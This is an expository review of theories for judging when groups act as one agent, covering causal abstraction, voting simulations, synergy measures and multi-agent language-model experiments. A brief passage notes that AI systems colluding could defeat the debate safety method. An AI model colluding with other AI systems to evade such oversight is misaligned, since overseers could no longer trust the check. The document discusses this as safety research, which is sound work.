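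In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit seeks a theory that represents a company and its employees by the same kind of mathematical object, can describe conflicts between the two levels, and includes something like goals. He compares the subject to the study of conflict before game theory, when military strategists and gamblers each understood part of it and few people expected mathematics to help. An earlier theory, *Cartesian Frames* (2021), combines agents into a "superagent" whose options can differ from those of its members, but Kulveit finds it better suited to actions than to goals. He uses Dennett's intentional stance to decide which groups count as agents.

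Jørgensen and colleagues' theory, published in April 2026, turns that stance into a mathematical criterion. A group is a collective agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with one rational agent correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the group.

### Decisions and the rules behind them

The theory builds on *causal games*, which Lewis Hammond and others set out in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). A causal game is a causal model that marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities. For the mouse on the icy floor, the diagram is a single row:

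choice → position → cheese

A *mechanised* game adds a second row above the first, with one *mechanism variable* for each variable below. The mouse's policy is above its choice, the slipperiness of the ice is above the mouse's position, and the experimenter's cheese-placing habit is above the cheese's location. An arrow runs down from each mechanism variable to the variable it governs. Arrows also run along the top row, from the slipperiness and the cheese-placing habit to the policy, because the mouse adapts to both.

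The two rows show different kinds of intervention. Pushing the mouse left once changes its position but gives it no chance to adapt. Making the ice permanently more slippery, and letting the mouse find out, changes a mechanism, so the mouse may change its policy.

An agent's policy is a *best response* if no other policy would give that agent higher expected utility, given what everyone else is doing. The agents are in a *Nash equilibrium* when all their policies are best responses to one another. Suppose Maya and Joe must decide separately whether to go to the opera or the football. An evening apart is worth nothing to either of them. The opera together is worth 2 to Maya and 1 to Joe, and the football together is worth 1 to Maya and 2 to Joe. Both going to the opera is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the football. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability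 2/3.

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent by a utility function and a notion of rationality, such as best response. A decision-maker is an agent in this sense if its policy is rational for that utility function no matter how the other mechanisms are set.

### What makes a simpler model correct

A *causal abstraction* is a simpler causal model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one. Suppose a library predicts its visits from the total number of books it buys. If novels and atlases attract equally many readers, buying 100 more books has the same effect whichever books they are, and the simple model is correct. If only novels attract readers, the effect depends on which books the library buys, so a model that contains only the total can't correctly predict the effect of every purchase.

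To compare two models, an investigator has to specify three things: which detailed variables correspond to each simple one, a rule τ that translates their values, and a rule ω that translates interventions. If V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the simple ones, the simple model is an abstraction when

P(τ(V) after intervention y) = P(V* after intervention ω(y))

for every intervention y that ω covers, including no intervention at all. For the heater shops, an investigator could change the shops' costs, let their programs settle, and summarise the resulting prices. A model of the shops as one agent should predict the same summary from the translated change in costs. The abstraction is *strong* if every intervention on the simple model corresponds to at least one that is possible on the detailed one.

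One can derive a strategic model of the agents from a causal model. *Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2026) proves that simplifying the causal model and then deriving the strategic model gives the same result as deriving the strategic model first and then simplifying it.

### Two parts that don't seek reward

Many programs that learn by trial and error have an *actor-critic* design. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action would bring. The actor's utility is Y, the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so it is highest when the prediction is accurate. Neither part is maximising reward. A shopkeeper who always follows a consultant's forecasts, and pays the consultant only for accuracy, has a similar arrangement.

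Suppose the actor can pull one of two levers. The left lever leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and the right lever with probability 0.7; otherwise they lead to state 0. State 1 gives a reward with probability 0.9 and state 0 with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts that the probability of reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for the left lever and 0.66 for the right, so the actor pulls the right. If an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to the left. A single agent that chose the lever most likely to give a reward would have made the same choices.

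Kenton and colleagues had used this design to discuss a puzzle that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019. If a reasonable-looking diagram treats only the critic as an agent, standard methods for analysing incentives imply that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, although it plainly steers both. Kenton and colleagues' own method finds two agents with different utilities. They also drew a coarser diagram with one agent, which gives the expected answer, but they didn't show why the two agents could be merged. Jørgensen and colleagues justified the merger by proving that a model with one reward-maximising agent is a strong abstraction of the pair. A safety analysis that checks only what each part maximises could therefore miss what the whole system pursues.

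The simple model leaves out the critic, so it is correct only while the critic can update its predictions. If someone froze those predictions at 0.26 and 0.66 and then swapped the rewards, the actor would keep pulling the right-hand lever.

The proof also assumes that the critic predicts correctly for both levers. The critic's utility doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on the prediction for the lever that the actor pulls. Suppose the critic wrongly predicts no reward from the right lever. The actor then pulls the left lever, and the critic's prediction for that lever is accurate. Neither can do better by changing alone, so this is also an equilibrium, but the pair doesn't maximise reward.

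### Members that never change their rules

Any behaviour is consistent with total indifference, so Jørgensen and colleagues require a non-trivial agent to respond differently to the same inputs in at least two settings of its surroundings. They prove that a group fails this requirement if every member follows a fixed rule, whatever happens to the other mechanisms. The result holds if the simple model is a strong abstraction and doesn't lump together different inputs to the group's decision.

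The proof starts with any two settings of the surroundings in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, an investigator could produce both settings in the detailed model. The members follow the same rules in both settings, so each member, and therefore the group, responds the same way to any given input.

The condition about inputs prevents an observer from mistaking a change in inputs for a change in the program. Suppose a fixed program charges £40 for a heater on weekdays and £60 at weekends. If the shop started opening on more weekends, the average price would rise, and an observer whose only recorded input was whether the shop was open might think that the program had adapted.

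A fixed rule can still react to events, so the heater shops' programs may respond to one another's prices every hour even if they have stopped learning. Under these conditions they can't form a non-trivial agent, but programs that are still learning might. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using results like this to check *debate*, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate could fail if the systems colluded, and a proof that they can't form a collective agent would give some assurance.

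It isn't always clear what counts as a fixed rule. A program that remembers last month's sales follows a fixed rule if the investigator treats its memory as an input, but a changing one if the investigator treats the memory as part of the rule. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar objection to Kenton and colleagues' method, which finds an agent in the mouse example when the diagram includes mechanism variables and none when it leaves them out. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by defining their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, without mechanism variables, while Jørgensen and colleagues' theory relies on these variables.

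### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

To measure how nearly a group behaves as one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. The smallest country had 99 citizens and the largest 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and a citizen's utility is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second is a cost that grows with the country's own pollution, and the third is the harm from everyone's pollution. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens.

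In the simple model, each country is a single agent with a utility of the same form, A·q − B·q² − D·Q². The country chooses q, which also adds to Q, so its best choice satisfies

A − 2Bq − 2DQ = 0.

If we write α for A/B and δ for D/B, this gives q = α/2 − δQ. Here α measures how much the country wants to pollute, and δ measures how far it cuts back when the world total is high. Adding up the five countries gives

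Q = ½Σα / (1 + Σδ).

Suppose every country has α = 20 and δ = 0.1. Total emissions are then 50/1.5 = 33.3, and each country emits 6.67. If a tax lowers α to 17 in one country, its emissions fall to 5.27, while each other country's emissions rise slightly to 6.77 because the world total is lower.

In the simulation, interventions, which can be thought of as taxes or advocacy, lowered individual citizens' a by up to 0.1, from starting values between 0.35 and 0.65. The investigators then had to learn ω, which maps the 1,000 individual changes to the goals of the five countries. One observation of a country's pollution can't determine both α and δ, so they assumed that the interventions changed only α.

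They estimated δ first. For each country, they intervened ten times on the citizens of other countries only, and measured how its pollution varied with the world total. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated interventions to produce a value of α for each country from all the individual changes, and tested it on 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicted the pollution level without any intervention.

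| Voting rule | Error of the single-agent model | Baseline error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The errors are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries. For comparison, total pollution would be about 8.3 if every citizen had average preferences and no one intervened.

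### Why the voting rules differ

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, and payments remove any advantage from lying. The country then chooses the pollution level that maximizes its citizens' total utility. This total has exactly the form assumed for the country's utility, with A equal to the sum of the citizens' a's, and likewise for B and D. The single-agent model is therefore correct by construction, and the small remaining error comes from imperfect training.

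Under median voting, the middle vote wins. If the same person always cast the middle vote, the country would behave like that person. A tax can change who is in the middle, but in a country of 99 or more people, the new middle voter will usually want almost the same amount of pollution as the old one. A single goal that shifts smoothly with the interventions then approximates the country's behaviour well.

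A random dictator is a citizen drawn by lot, whose preferences decide the country's pollution. In any one draw, the country acts as a perfectly rational agent with the dictator's goal. But the next dictator may have different preferences, and the neural network can't predict from the interventions who will be drawn. The country then resembles Maya and Joe taking turns to do the shopping. Jørgensen and colleagues helped the model by supplying the average δ of the country's citizens, because their usual estimate would have been biased, but the model still did worse than the baseline.

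A single-agent description may still exist despite this failure, because the criterion compares probabilities and the simulation tested forecasts of a single number. A model in which each country's goal was random might match the spread of outcomes well, though it would be odd to call such a goal stable.

Like the tests of household purchases, this test can't show whose goal a country is pursuing, so a country with a permanent dictator would presumably do well on it too. A country that uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism can more plausibly be said to have its own goal, because it maximises a compromise among its citizens' goals.

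### How much the countries' goals contributed

The reductions in error don't show that treating countries as agents made the predictions accurate. Rearranging the formula for a country's pollution gives α = 2(q + δQ), so once δ is fixed, some value of α will fit any level of pollution a country could choose. The assumption of rationality rules out nothing in a single case, so most of the accuracy must come from how well the neural network learned which interventions lead to which values of α. A network trained to predict pollution directly, without any mention of goals, might have done equally well, but Jørgensen and colleagues compared their model only with a constant forecast.

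The estimate of δ is a better test, because it requires a country to respond to the world total in a regular way while its own citizens' preferences stay the same. A stricter test would make each country's α depend only on interventions on its own citizens, so that a fixed goal would have to predict how the country reacts when its neighbours tax pollution. The network was instead free to use changes in one country to adjust another country's goal.

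*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm. The paper reports perfect matches even for language models with random settings, which had learned nothing. The voting simulation is less vulnerable to this problem because pollution means the same thing in both models and the investigators tested the mapping on new interventions. But the risk of a meaningless match grows when an investigator can also choose what counts as the group's decision.

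*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the related question of which operations on a system should count as evidence for an abstraction. Jørgensen and colleagues leave it to each application to restrict the mapping. This is reasonable for a general theory, but it means investigators should fix the restrictions before seeing the results.

The simulation also favours the single-agent model in other ways. The countries' utility has the same form as the citizens'. Investigators studying a real state would have to guess the form, and might miss a real goal if they guessed wrong. All the results come from one simulated population, whose members always reach an equilibrium. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realism.

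### Sharing a goal isn't enough

Suppose Maya and Joe now have the same preferences. Both value an evening together at the football at 2, an evening together at the opera at 1, and an evening apart at 0. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick the football. But if each expects the other to go to the opera, going to the opera is a best response for both. They have two stable outcomes and the single agent has one, so by Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion they aren't a collective agent.

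The conclusion changes if each of them assumes the other will respond to their choice. Maya then reasons that Joe will follow her to the football, Joe reasons likewise, and the pair always picks the better outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues call this *first mover* rationality. Whether the same two people with the same goal form a collective agent therefore depends on how they reason about each other. This matters for AI systems, which may interact with copies of themselves or be able to read one another's settings.

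The theory can accommodate other kinds of reasoning, including agents that find only roughly the best policy. However, it describes the policies agents settle on, not how they reach them. Learning programs can keep cycling through strategies in response to one another without ever settling, and the present models don't capture this. If the heater shops' prices kept rising and collapsing, an investigator would need a different model.

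### Breaking an agent into parts

Another theory starts with the whole and describes what agents it might contain. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) models an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, and combines the probabilities of a group's members by *logarithmic pooling*. The group's probability for an outcome is proportional to the product of the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight. For example, suppose a group has two members, each with a weight of one half. If one gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.5 each, the group gives them 2/3 and 1/3.

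The paper proves that one can split an agent this way into any number of different subagents, so a split that reproduces the agent's behaviour is weak evidence that those parts exist. The paper also notes that an agent can fit well with a group while some of its parts do not. For example, a worker may share the firm's aims but have a desire to sleep that conflicts with them.

Jørgensen and colleagues meet Kulveit's first requirement by defining agents the same way at both levels. They do less to describe relations between the levels, because their simple model replaces the citizens with countries. Kulveit wants to be able to describe a company that tries to make its employees more loyal, which would require one model to include both the company and the employees.

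### What a real collective would have to supply

To apply the criterion to the heater shops, an investigator would first have to say which prices make up the group's decision and which goal the group supposedly has. They would then need many interventions, such as changes in individual shops' costs, with a record of who was affected and by how much. The simulation used 1,000 interventions for training, whereas economists studying how British couples spend their money have had only a handful of benefit reforms over several decades.

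The interventions must also last long enough for the members to notice and adapt. A one-day discount from a supplier would show how the pricing programs react to an input, but not whether they would learn a different policy. Some should be of a kind the model hasn't been applied to before, because a new seller or a collapse in demand tests the supposed goal more severely than another small change in costs.

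The investigator should also make two forecasts for comparison, one from models of the individual shops and one from a flexible statistical model that contains no agents. A single-agent model that predicts only as well as these can still be useful if it is much quicker to compute, or if nobody can observe the members' inner workings well enough to model them.

Such data is easiest to collect from groups of AI agents, since an experimenter can change one agent's instructions, rerun the group and repeat this thousands of times. Jørgensen and colleagues propose studying groups of language models, each with its own instructions and objectives. For larger systems, they suggest treating each agent's entire policy as a single move in a simpler game, which would leave far fewer possibilities to compare.

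## Whether the whole carries information its parts do not

Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion requires a proposed goal and, in practice, hundreds of interventions. Often an observer has only a record of what each member did. The observer can still use it to ask a more limited question, which is whether the group as a whole provides information about what will happen next that its members, taken one at a time, do not. Information theory can give an exact meaning to the common description of a good team as "more than the sum of its parts" in this sense.

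### Two coins and a lamp

*Mutual information* is how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. We can measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. If H(Y) is our uncertainty about Y, and H(Y|X) is what remains once we know X, then

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a lamp lights if exactly one coin shows heads, a rule called *exclusive or*. The lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so there is one bit to learn. Seeing only one coin gives 0 bits, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off, but seeing both gives 1 bit. Information that several parts give jointly and no part gives alone is called *synergy*.

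Now suppose someone glues the coins together so that they always match, and the lamp lights when they show heads. Either coin gives 1 bit of information about the lamp, and looking at the other adds nothing. This is *redundancy*, information that several parts each give on their own. If the coins are separate again and the lamp follows only the first, the first coin gives 1 bit of *unique* information.

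Most real cases are mixtures. In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed *partial information decomposition*, which divides what two sources reveal about a target as follows:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy.

The first source alone gives the redundancy plus unique₁, and the second alone gives the redundancy plus unique₂. An observer can measure three totals but has four unknowns, so they need one more rule, usually a definition of redundancy. Researchers haven't agreed on which definition to use.

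The choice of definition can change the answer considerably. Suppose Ada and Ben each vote yes or no with equal probability, and the library opens on Sunday only if both vote yes. The two votes together give 0.81 bits about the outcome, and each alone gives 0.31. A common definition sets redundancy to the smaller of the individual amounts, here 0.31, which leaves 0.50 for synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026) work through the same rule with a different definition in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They define synergy as the most information one could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either vote on its own. Here that means revealing whether the votes differed, which gives only 0.31 bits.

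### Subtracting the parts

In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) proposed a test that doesn't require a definition of redundancy. The observer picks some feature V of the whole group, such as its total output, and measures how well V predicts its own future. The observer then subtracts how well each member, taken alone, predicts the same thing:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V later).

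A positive Ψ means the whole carries predictive information beyond what its members carry individually. The review *Greater than the parts* (2021) notes that this conclusion holds under any definition of redundancy.

One of Rosas and colleagues' examples works like a row of ten flickering lamps. Each lamp is on or off at random, but 90% of the time the number of lit lamps stays odd or stays even from one step to the next. Knowing whether the current number is odd gives 0.53 bits of information about whether the next one will be, while knowing the state of any single lamp gives none, so Ψ is 0.53.

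Redundancy can make Ψ negative. Suppose ten shops share a power supply that is equally likely to be on or off at noon and never changes before one o'clock. The state of the supply at noon gives 1 bit of information about its state at one o'clock. Each shop's lights at noon give the same bit, so the test subtracts it ten times, and Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9.

A negative score doesn't rule out synergy. Suppose each shop also has a battery-powered lamp that flickers like those in the row, except that the count now always stays odd or always stays even. If V records both the power supply and the count, the whole predicts 2 bits of its own future. Each shop still gives 1 bit, so Ψ is −8, although there is 1 bit of synergy. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct for the repeated subtraction by adding back the information that all the members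 share. Here that adds 9 bits, which gives the right answers of 0 for the earlier example and 1 for this one. Further corrections deal with information that only some members share, but they take more computing, and the observer must choose a definition of redundancy after all.

### Ten agents guess a number

Riedl (2025) applied these ideas to groups of language models in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when its numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many others there are.

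If the target is 137 and all ten agents guess 14, the total is 140, which is too high. If they all guess 13, the total is 130, which is too low. Agents that reason identically will alternate between these guesses forever. To win, they have to make different guesses, for example with seven guessing 14 and three guessing 13. Human groups can reliably solve the game by settling into different roles.

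Riedl ran 200 groups of ten agents in each of three conditions, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the first condition, the agents received only the rules and advice to keep halving the range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, Riedl gave the agents personas and told them to think about what the others might guess and to complement it.

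Riedl measured how far each guess was from an equal share of the target, reduced this to "high" or "low", and calculated Ψ with the group's total error as V. Riedl separately measured the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting the pair's next guesses. Riedl also measured how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and how much of that the best pair among them could predict alone.

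Short records make random data look informative, so Riedl compared each group's record with shuffled versions of it. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps each round's total the same but destroys any lasting roles. The other rearranges the rounds in short blocks, which disrupts how agents adjust to one another over time.

| | Rules only | Personas | Personas, and thinking about others |
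|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ above its shuffled level | yes (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | yes (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | yes (p = 0.02) |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents predict the group's next error | no (p = 0.97) | no (p = 0.85) | yes (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

Only the groups told to think about others showed a stable alignment with the group's error, which is what the game is about. The agents in these groups also differed most from one another in how they guessed. But the proportion of groups that found the target didn't differ significantly between conditions.

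The alignment was mostly redundancy rather than synergy. In the groups told to think about others, three agents predicted the next error barely better than the best two of them, and Riedl calls the resulting state "robust but informationally redundant". These groups also had the fewest significant results for synergy between pairs. The prompt seems to have given the agents a common orientation more than it made them depend on one another.

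Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl measured both over the first ten rounds, because groups that solve the game quickly have less time to develop any pattern, and used statistical weights to allow for the 23% of groups that had already finished by then. It is plausible that both are needed, since different roles help only if everyone is correcting the same error. The evidence that the prompt improved results by raising synergy is weaker (p = 0.053).

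Some of the findings depend on how the data are analyzed. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, synergy between pairs disappeared from the groups told to think about others (p = 0.99). When Riedl instead compared the groups with simulated agents that halve the range and ignore everyone else, only the groups told to think about others showed synergy between pairs (p = 0.025). Other models also behaved differently. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B solved the game at most 14% of the time, and agents running on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, often got stuck in loops while reasoning about what the others were doing.

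### Few significant groups, one overwhelming total

About 21 of the 600 groups (3.5%) had a Ψ significantly above that of their shuffled versions at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 30 that chance alone should produce. Yet when Riedl pooled all the p-values, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

Riedl pooled the groups' p-values with Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln p over all the groups. If there is no effect, −ln p averages 1. To reach a pooled p-value of 10⁻¹⁶ with 600 groups, it has to average about 1.37. Twenty-one small p-values can't account for that, because a comparison with 200 shuffles can't give a p-value much below 0.005 unless it gives exactly zero. The other groups' p-values must also have been low, with a geometric average of about 0.3 or less, compared with 0.43 expected by chance.

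A school could show the same pattern if most of its pupils were slightly taller than the national median but hardly any were in the tallest 5%. The evidence that its pupils differ from the country's would be overwhelming, though few would stand out individually. Riedl's other figures fit this explanation. In the unadjusted data, more than three-quarters of the groups scored above the median of their own shuffles. The typical excess fell from 0.19 to 0.07 once Riedl removed steady trends over time, so part of the excess probably came from agents drifting in the same direction.

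This still doesn't explain why fewer groups than expected passed individually. If every group's score had simply shifted upwards, more than 5% should have passed. Perhaps the shuffled scores vary more widely than the real ones, which would make them a poor standard for judging a single group. A p-value of zero may also have distorted Fisher's total. Some calculations record zero when no shuffle beats a group's real score, and a single zero makes the total infinite.

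The proportion of significant groups does not reliably predict the pooled result. With Llama 3.1 8B, the proportion was 3.3%, almost the same as with GPT-4.1, but the pooled p-value was 1. With GPT-4.1 and guesses sorted into three levels, the proportion was 5.8% and the pooled result was again overwhelmingly significant. The pooled test is good evidence that the GPT-4.1 groups, as a population, differ from their shuffled versions. It cannot show whether a particular team is integrated, which is what someone investigating a real market or platform would want to know.

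### A standard for claims of emergence

In an October 2026 paper, Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They apply this criterion to the components of a language model, to teams of agents, and to people working with AI. Researchers currently use "synergy" for several different things, including any case in which a team outperforms its members.

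Redundancy can help a group cope with the loss of a member. If every nurse on a ward knows every patient's allergies, the ward can manage when one nurse is ill. Synergy can make the group depend on every member, as when each nurse knows only one digit of the code to the medicine cabinet. Riedl and Rosas cite a similar result from inside language models, where disabling the most synergistic components harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones did.

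They also ask researchers to state what they counted as parts, which outcome they chose and what time step they used, because the theory doesn't settle any of these. They warn that a complicated joint pattern doesn't prove that an equally complicated mechanism produced it. Most claims about emergent teams would be easier to check if researchers followed these rules.

Their summary of Riedl's experiment overstates the results, however. They write that prompting agents to think about others shifts coordination "toward synergy dominance", although those groups had the least synergy between pairs and their alignment was largely redundant. Their standard also requires knowing what the task is. When a collective may have a goal nobody gave it, the observer has to guess which outcome matters.

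### Finding the boundary

All these tests take the list of members as given. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, try to find the boundary from the data. They are mainly interested in biology, where an ant colony or a virus doesn't fit the usual idea of an organism, but they intend the method to cover cultural and technological systems too. They propose that an individual is a collection of things that carries information from its own past into its future.

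They divide the world into a system S and its environment E, and ask where the information about the system's next state comes from. For a heater shop that sets a high or low price each week, S could be the shop's price and E its rivals' price. The table gives the three quantities they define, in bits, for four simple pricing rules. In the first three rows, the two current prices are independent, and each is equally likely to be high or low.

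| How the shop sets its next price | I(next S; S) | I(next S; S, given E) | I(next S; E, given S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its own price | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies its rivals' price | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| High if exactly one of the two prices was high | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats its own price, which always equals its rivals' | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Krakauer and colleagues call the first quantity *organismal* individuality, the second *colonial* individuality and the third *environmental determination*. The third row repeats the exclusive-or lamp example, with the shop and its rivals in place of the two coins.

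In the last row, the shop's prices would look exactly the same if it were copying its rivals, so observation alone cannot separate the two explanations. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, makes the general point that no measure of their contents can tell exact copies of an object apart, but disturbing one and seeing whether the disturbance reaches the other can. Doubrovinski proves that two systems can have identical histories and still differ in which individuals they contain. The proofs concern cellular automata, simple grids of cells that update by a fixed rule, but the same difficulty arises when investigating shops whose prices always match.

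Krakauer and colleagues suggest finding a boundary by adding variables to the system one at a time and keeping those that help predict its future. One difficulty is the number of possible boundaries. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is 1,022 for ten agents and more than a billion for thirty.

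A more serious problem is that the first two quantities never fall as the system grows. Adding an irrelevant shop does not lower the score, so the largest possible system always scores at least as high as any other. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that a precise boundary would require some penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, a study of simulated ecosystems, uses a stricter rule. It counts a group of species as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and any addition makes the prediction worse. That rule can give a precise boundary, but only if the score can fall as the system grows.

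The boundary may also move over time. *Community First Theory* reports measurements of the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena* as cells divided into communities of eight. Early on, 97% of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. By the middle phase, 27% had become largely self-determined, and some of the coupling then returned. A project team might show the same pattern if it works closely at the start, splits up the work and reconvenes before a deadline. The result would then depend on which week the observer chose to measure.

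Requiring that a system's present state predict its future is also a weak test, since even a planet passes it easily. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer and colleagues wrote that an account of individuals also needs some mechanism for correcting errors, which would help to distinguish organisms from other physical objects. This requirement brings back the older test of goal-directedness, which is whether a system returns to its course after a disturbance.

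### Integration in conversation

*Integrated information*, or phi, is a related measure that neuroscientists led by Giulio Tononi developed to quantify consciousness. Whether it does so is disputed, but researchers can calculate versions of it for any system whose states they can record. One version splits the system into two parts and subtracts what each part predicts about its own future from what the whole predicts:

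φ = I(whole now; whole later) − I(part 1 now; part 1 later) − I(part 2 now; part 2 later).

The observer uses the split that makes the two parts as independent as possible, so a group made of two cliques that ignore each other scores close to zero.

Suppose Maya and Joe each start with a red or a blue hat, chosen by coin toss, and swap hats every morning. Today's two hats together give 2 bits of information about tomorrow's. Each person's hat today gives 0 bits about that person's hat tomorrow, so φ = 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. If they keep their own hats instead, each person's hat gives 1 bit, so φ = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

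Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, calculated phi for 68 groups of four people who had worked together on tasks such as brainstorming, word puzzles and remembering images. Some groups talked face to face and others used text chat. Phi was calculated only from who was speaking, or who posted a message, at each moment. Groups with higher phi tended to have higher collective intelligence, a single score that summarises a group's results across many tasks (r = 0.37, p = 0.003). This correlation accounts for about 14% of the variation between groups. The 2017 preprint also gives separate correlations of 0.40 for face-to-face groups and 0.35 for online groups.

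They then examined the editing histories of 999 Wikipedia articles. Groups of editors with higher phi generally produced articles that Wikipedia's community rated more highly, but the relation was weak, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.13. After allowing for the number of editors and edits, articles in the second-highest quality class had clearly higher phi than those in the lowest, but articles in the highest class did not.

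Finally, Engel and Malone found that phi rose over six years in samples of 100 machines sending data through one part of the internet. This result needs more caution, because the calculation at first failed or gave impossible values in two-thirds of cases, and they had to keep discarding the machines whose activity varied least until it worked. They also had no measure of how well the internet was performing, so the rise can't be linked to capability.

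The group study is the most useful of the three, but it doesn't show that integration makes groups perform better. Capable people may hold livelier conversations. Engel and Malone acknowledge that something simpler, such as how evenly the members take part, might predict performance equally well. Phi also didn't depend on what anyone said, so four people taking turns to talk about football could score as highly as four people solving the puzzle.

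### A jam, a flock and an obedient firm

A traffic jam can drift backwards along a motorway for an hour while cars join at one end and leave at the other. Its current position predicts its position in five minutes well, even if every driver in it has changed by then. By Krakauer and colleagues' standard, it might well count as an individual. But if the police open another lane, the jam disperses, and nothing acts to bring it back.

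Flocks are a similar case. Rosas and colleagues simulated ten birds that steer towards the centre of the flock, avoid their nearest neighbour and match the direction of birds nearby. None of these rules specifies a destination, yet Sas and colleagues detected emergence in such flocks with their corrected measure. When the birds don't avoid one another, they circle in a tight mass, and redundancy pulls the original Ψ below zero. A flock may have the goal of staying together, but testing that would require scattering the birds and seeing whether they regroup.

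A goal can also exist with almost no synergy. Suppose a removal firm's dispatcher sends all ten workers to one of two addresses each day, and they all go. Any one worker's location at noon is then enough to predict where the firm will be at one o'clock. If the two addresses are equally likely, Ψ is −9, as it was for the ten shops with a shared power supply, and the corrected score is 0 in both cases. But unlike the power supply, the firm will work around a problem, for example by hiring another van if its own breaks down.

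Synergy could be more helpful for telling whether the removal firm's goal is just the dispatcher's. If one member's state predicts everything the group will do, that member is the obvious place to look for the goal. If no single member's state does, the explanation for the group's behaviour may lie in how the members combine. Even then, the group may have no goal, as with the two coins and the lamp.

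Riedl instructed every agent to help its group reach the mystery number, so the experiment shows how agents coordinate on a goal they were given. To look for a goal of the group's own, an experimenter could withdraw the instruction halfway through and see whether the group kept correcting its total.

The heater shops would be a hard case for all these measures. When their prices rise and fall together, each shop's price gives much the same information about the next average price, so redundancy is high and Ψ is likely to be negative. This would be true whether the programs had learned to follow one another or were all passing on the same wholesale cost. Raising one shop's costs and watching whether the others' prices move would distinguish these explanations better than a longer record of prices would.

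## Measuring the capability of human groups

The collective intelligence score that Engel and Malone compared with phi measures capability. Psychologists first developed the method behind it for individuals. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained this. More than a century later, a team led by Anita Woolley tested whether the same pattern holds for groups.

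### From correlations to a factor

Suppose 200 pub-quiz teams each solve a crossword, plan a delivery route, think of uses for a brick and copy out a long text. The table shows the correlation between scores on each pair of tasks. A correlation of 0 means that a team's score on one task does not help predict its score on the other, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts it perfectly.

| | Crossword | Route | Ideas | Copying |
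|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword | 1 | | | |
| Route | 0.48 | 1 | | |
| Ideas | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 | |
| Copying | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, so one hidden quantity might account for them all. Each task's *loading* is its correlation with that quantity. If nothing else connects two tasks, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. We can therefore find the crossword's loading from three numbers in the table, because the other two loadings cancel out:

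loading² = (0.48 × 0.40) / 0.30 = 0.64,

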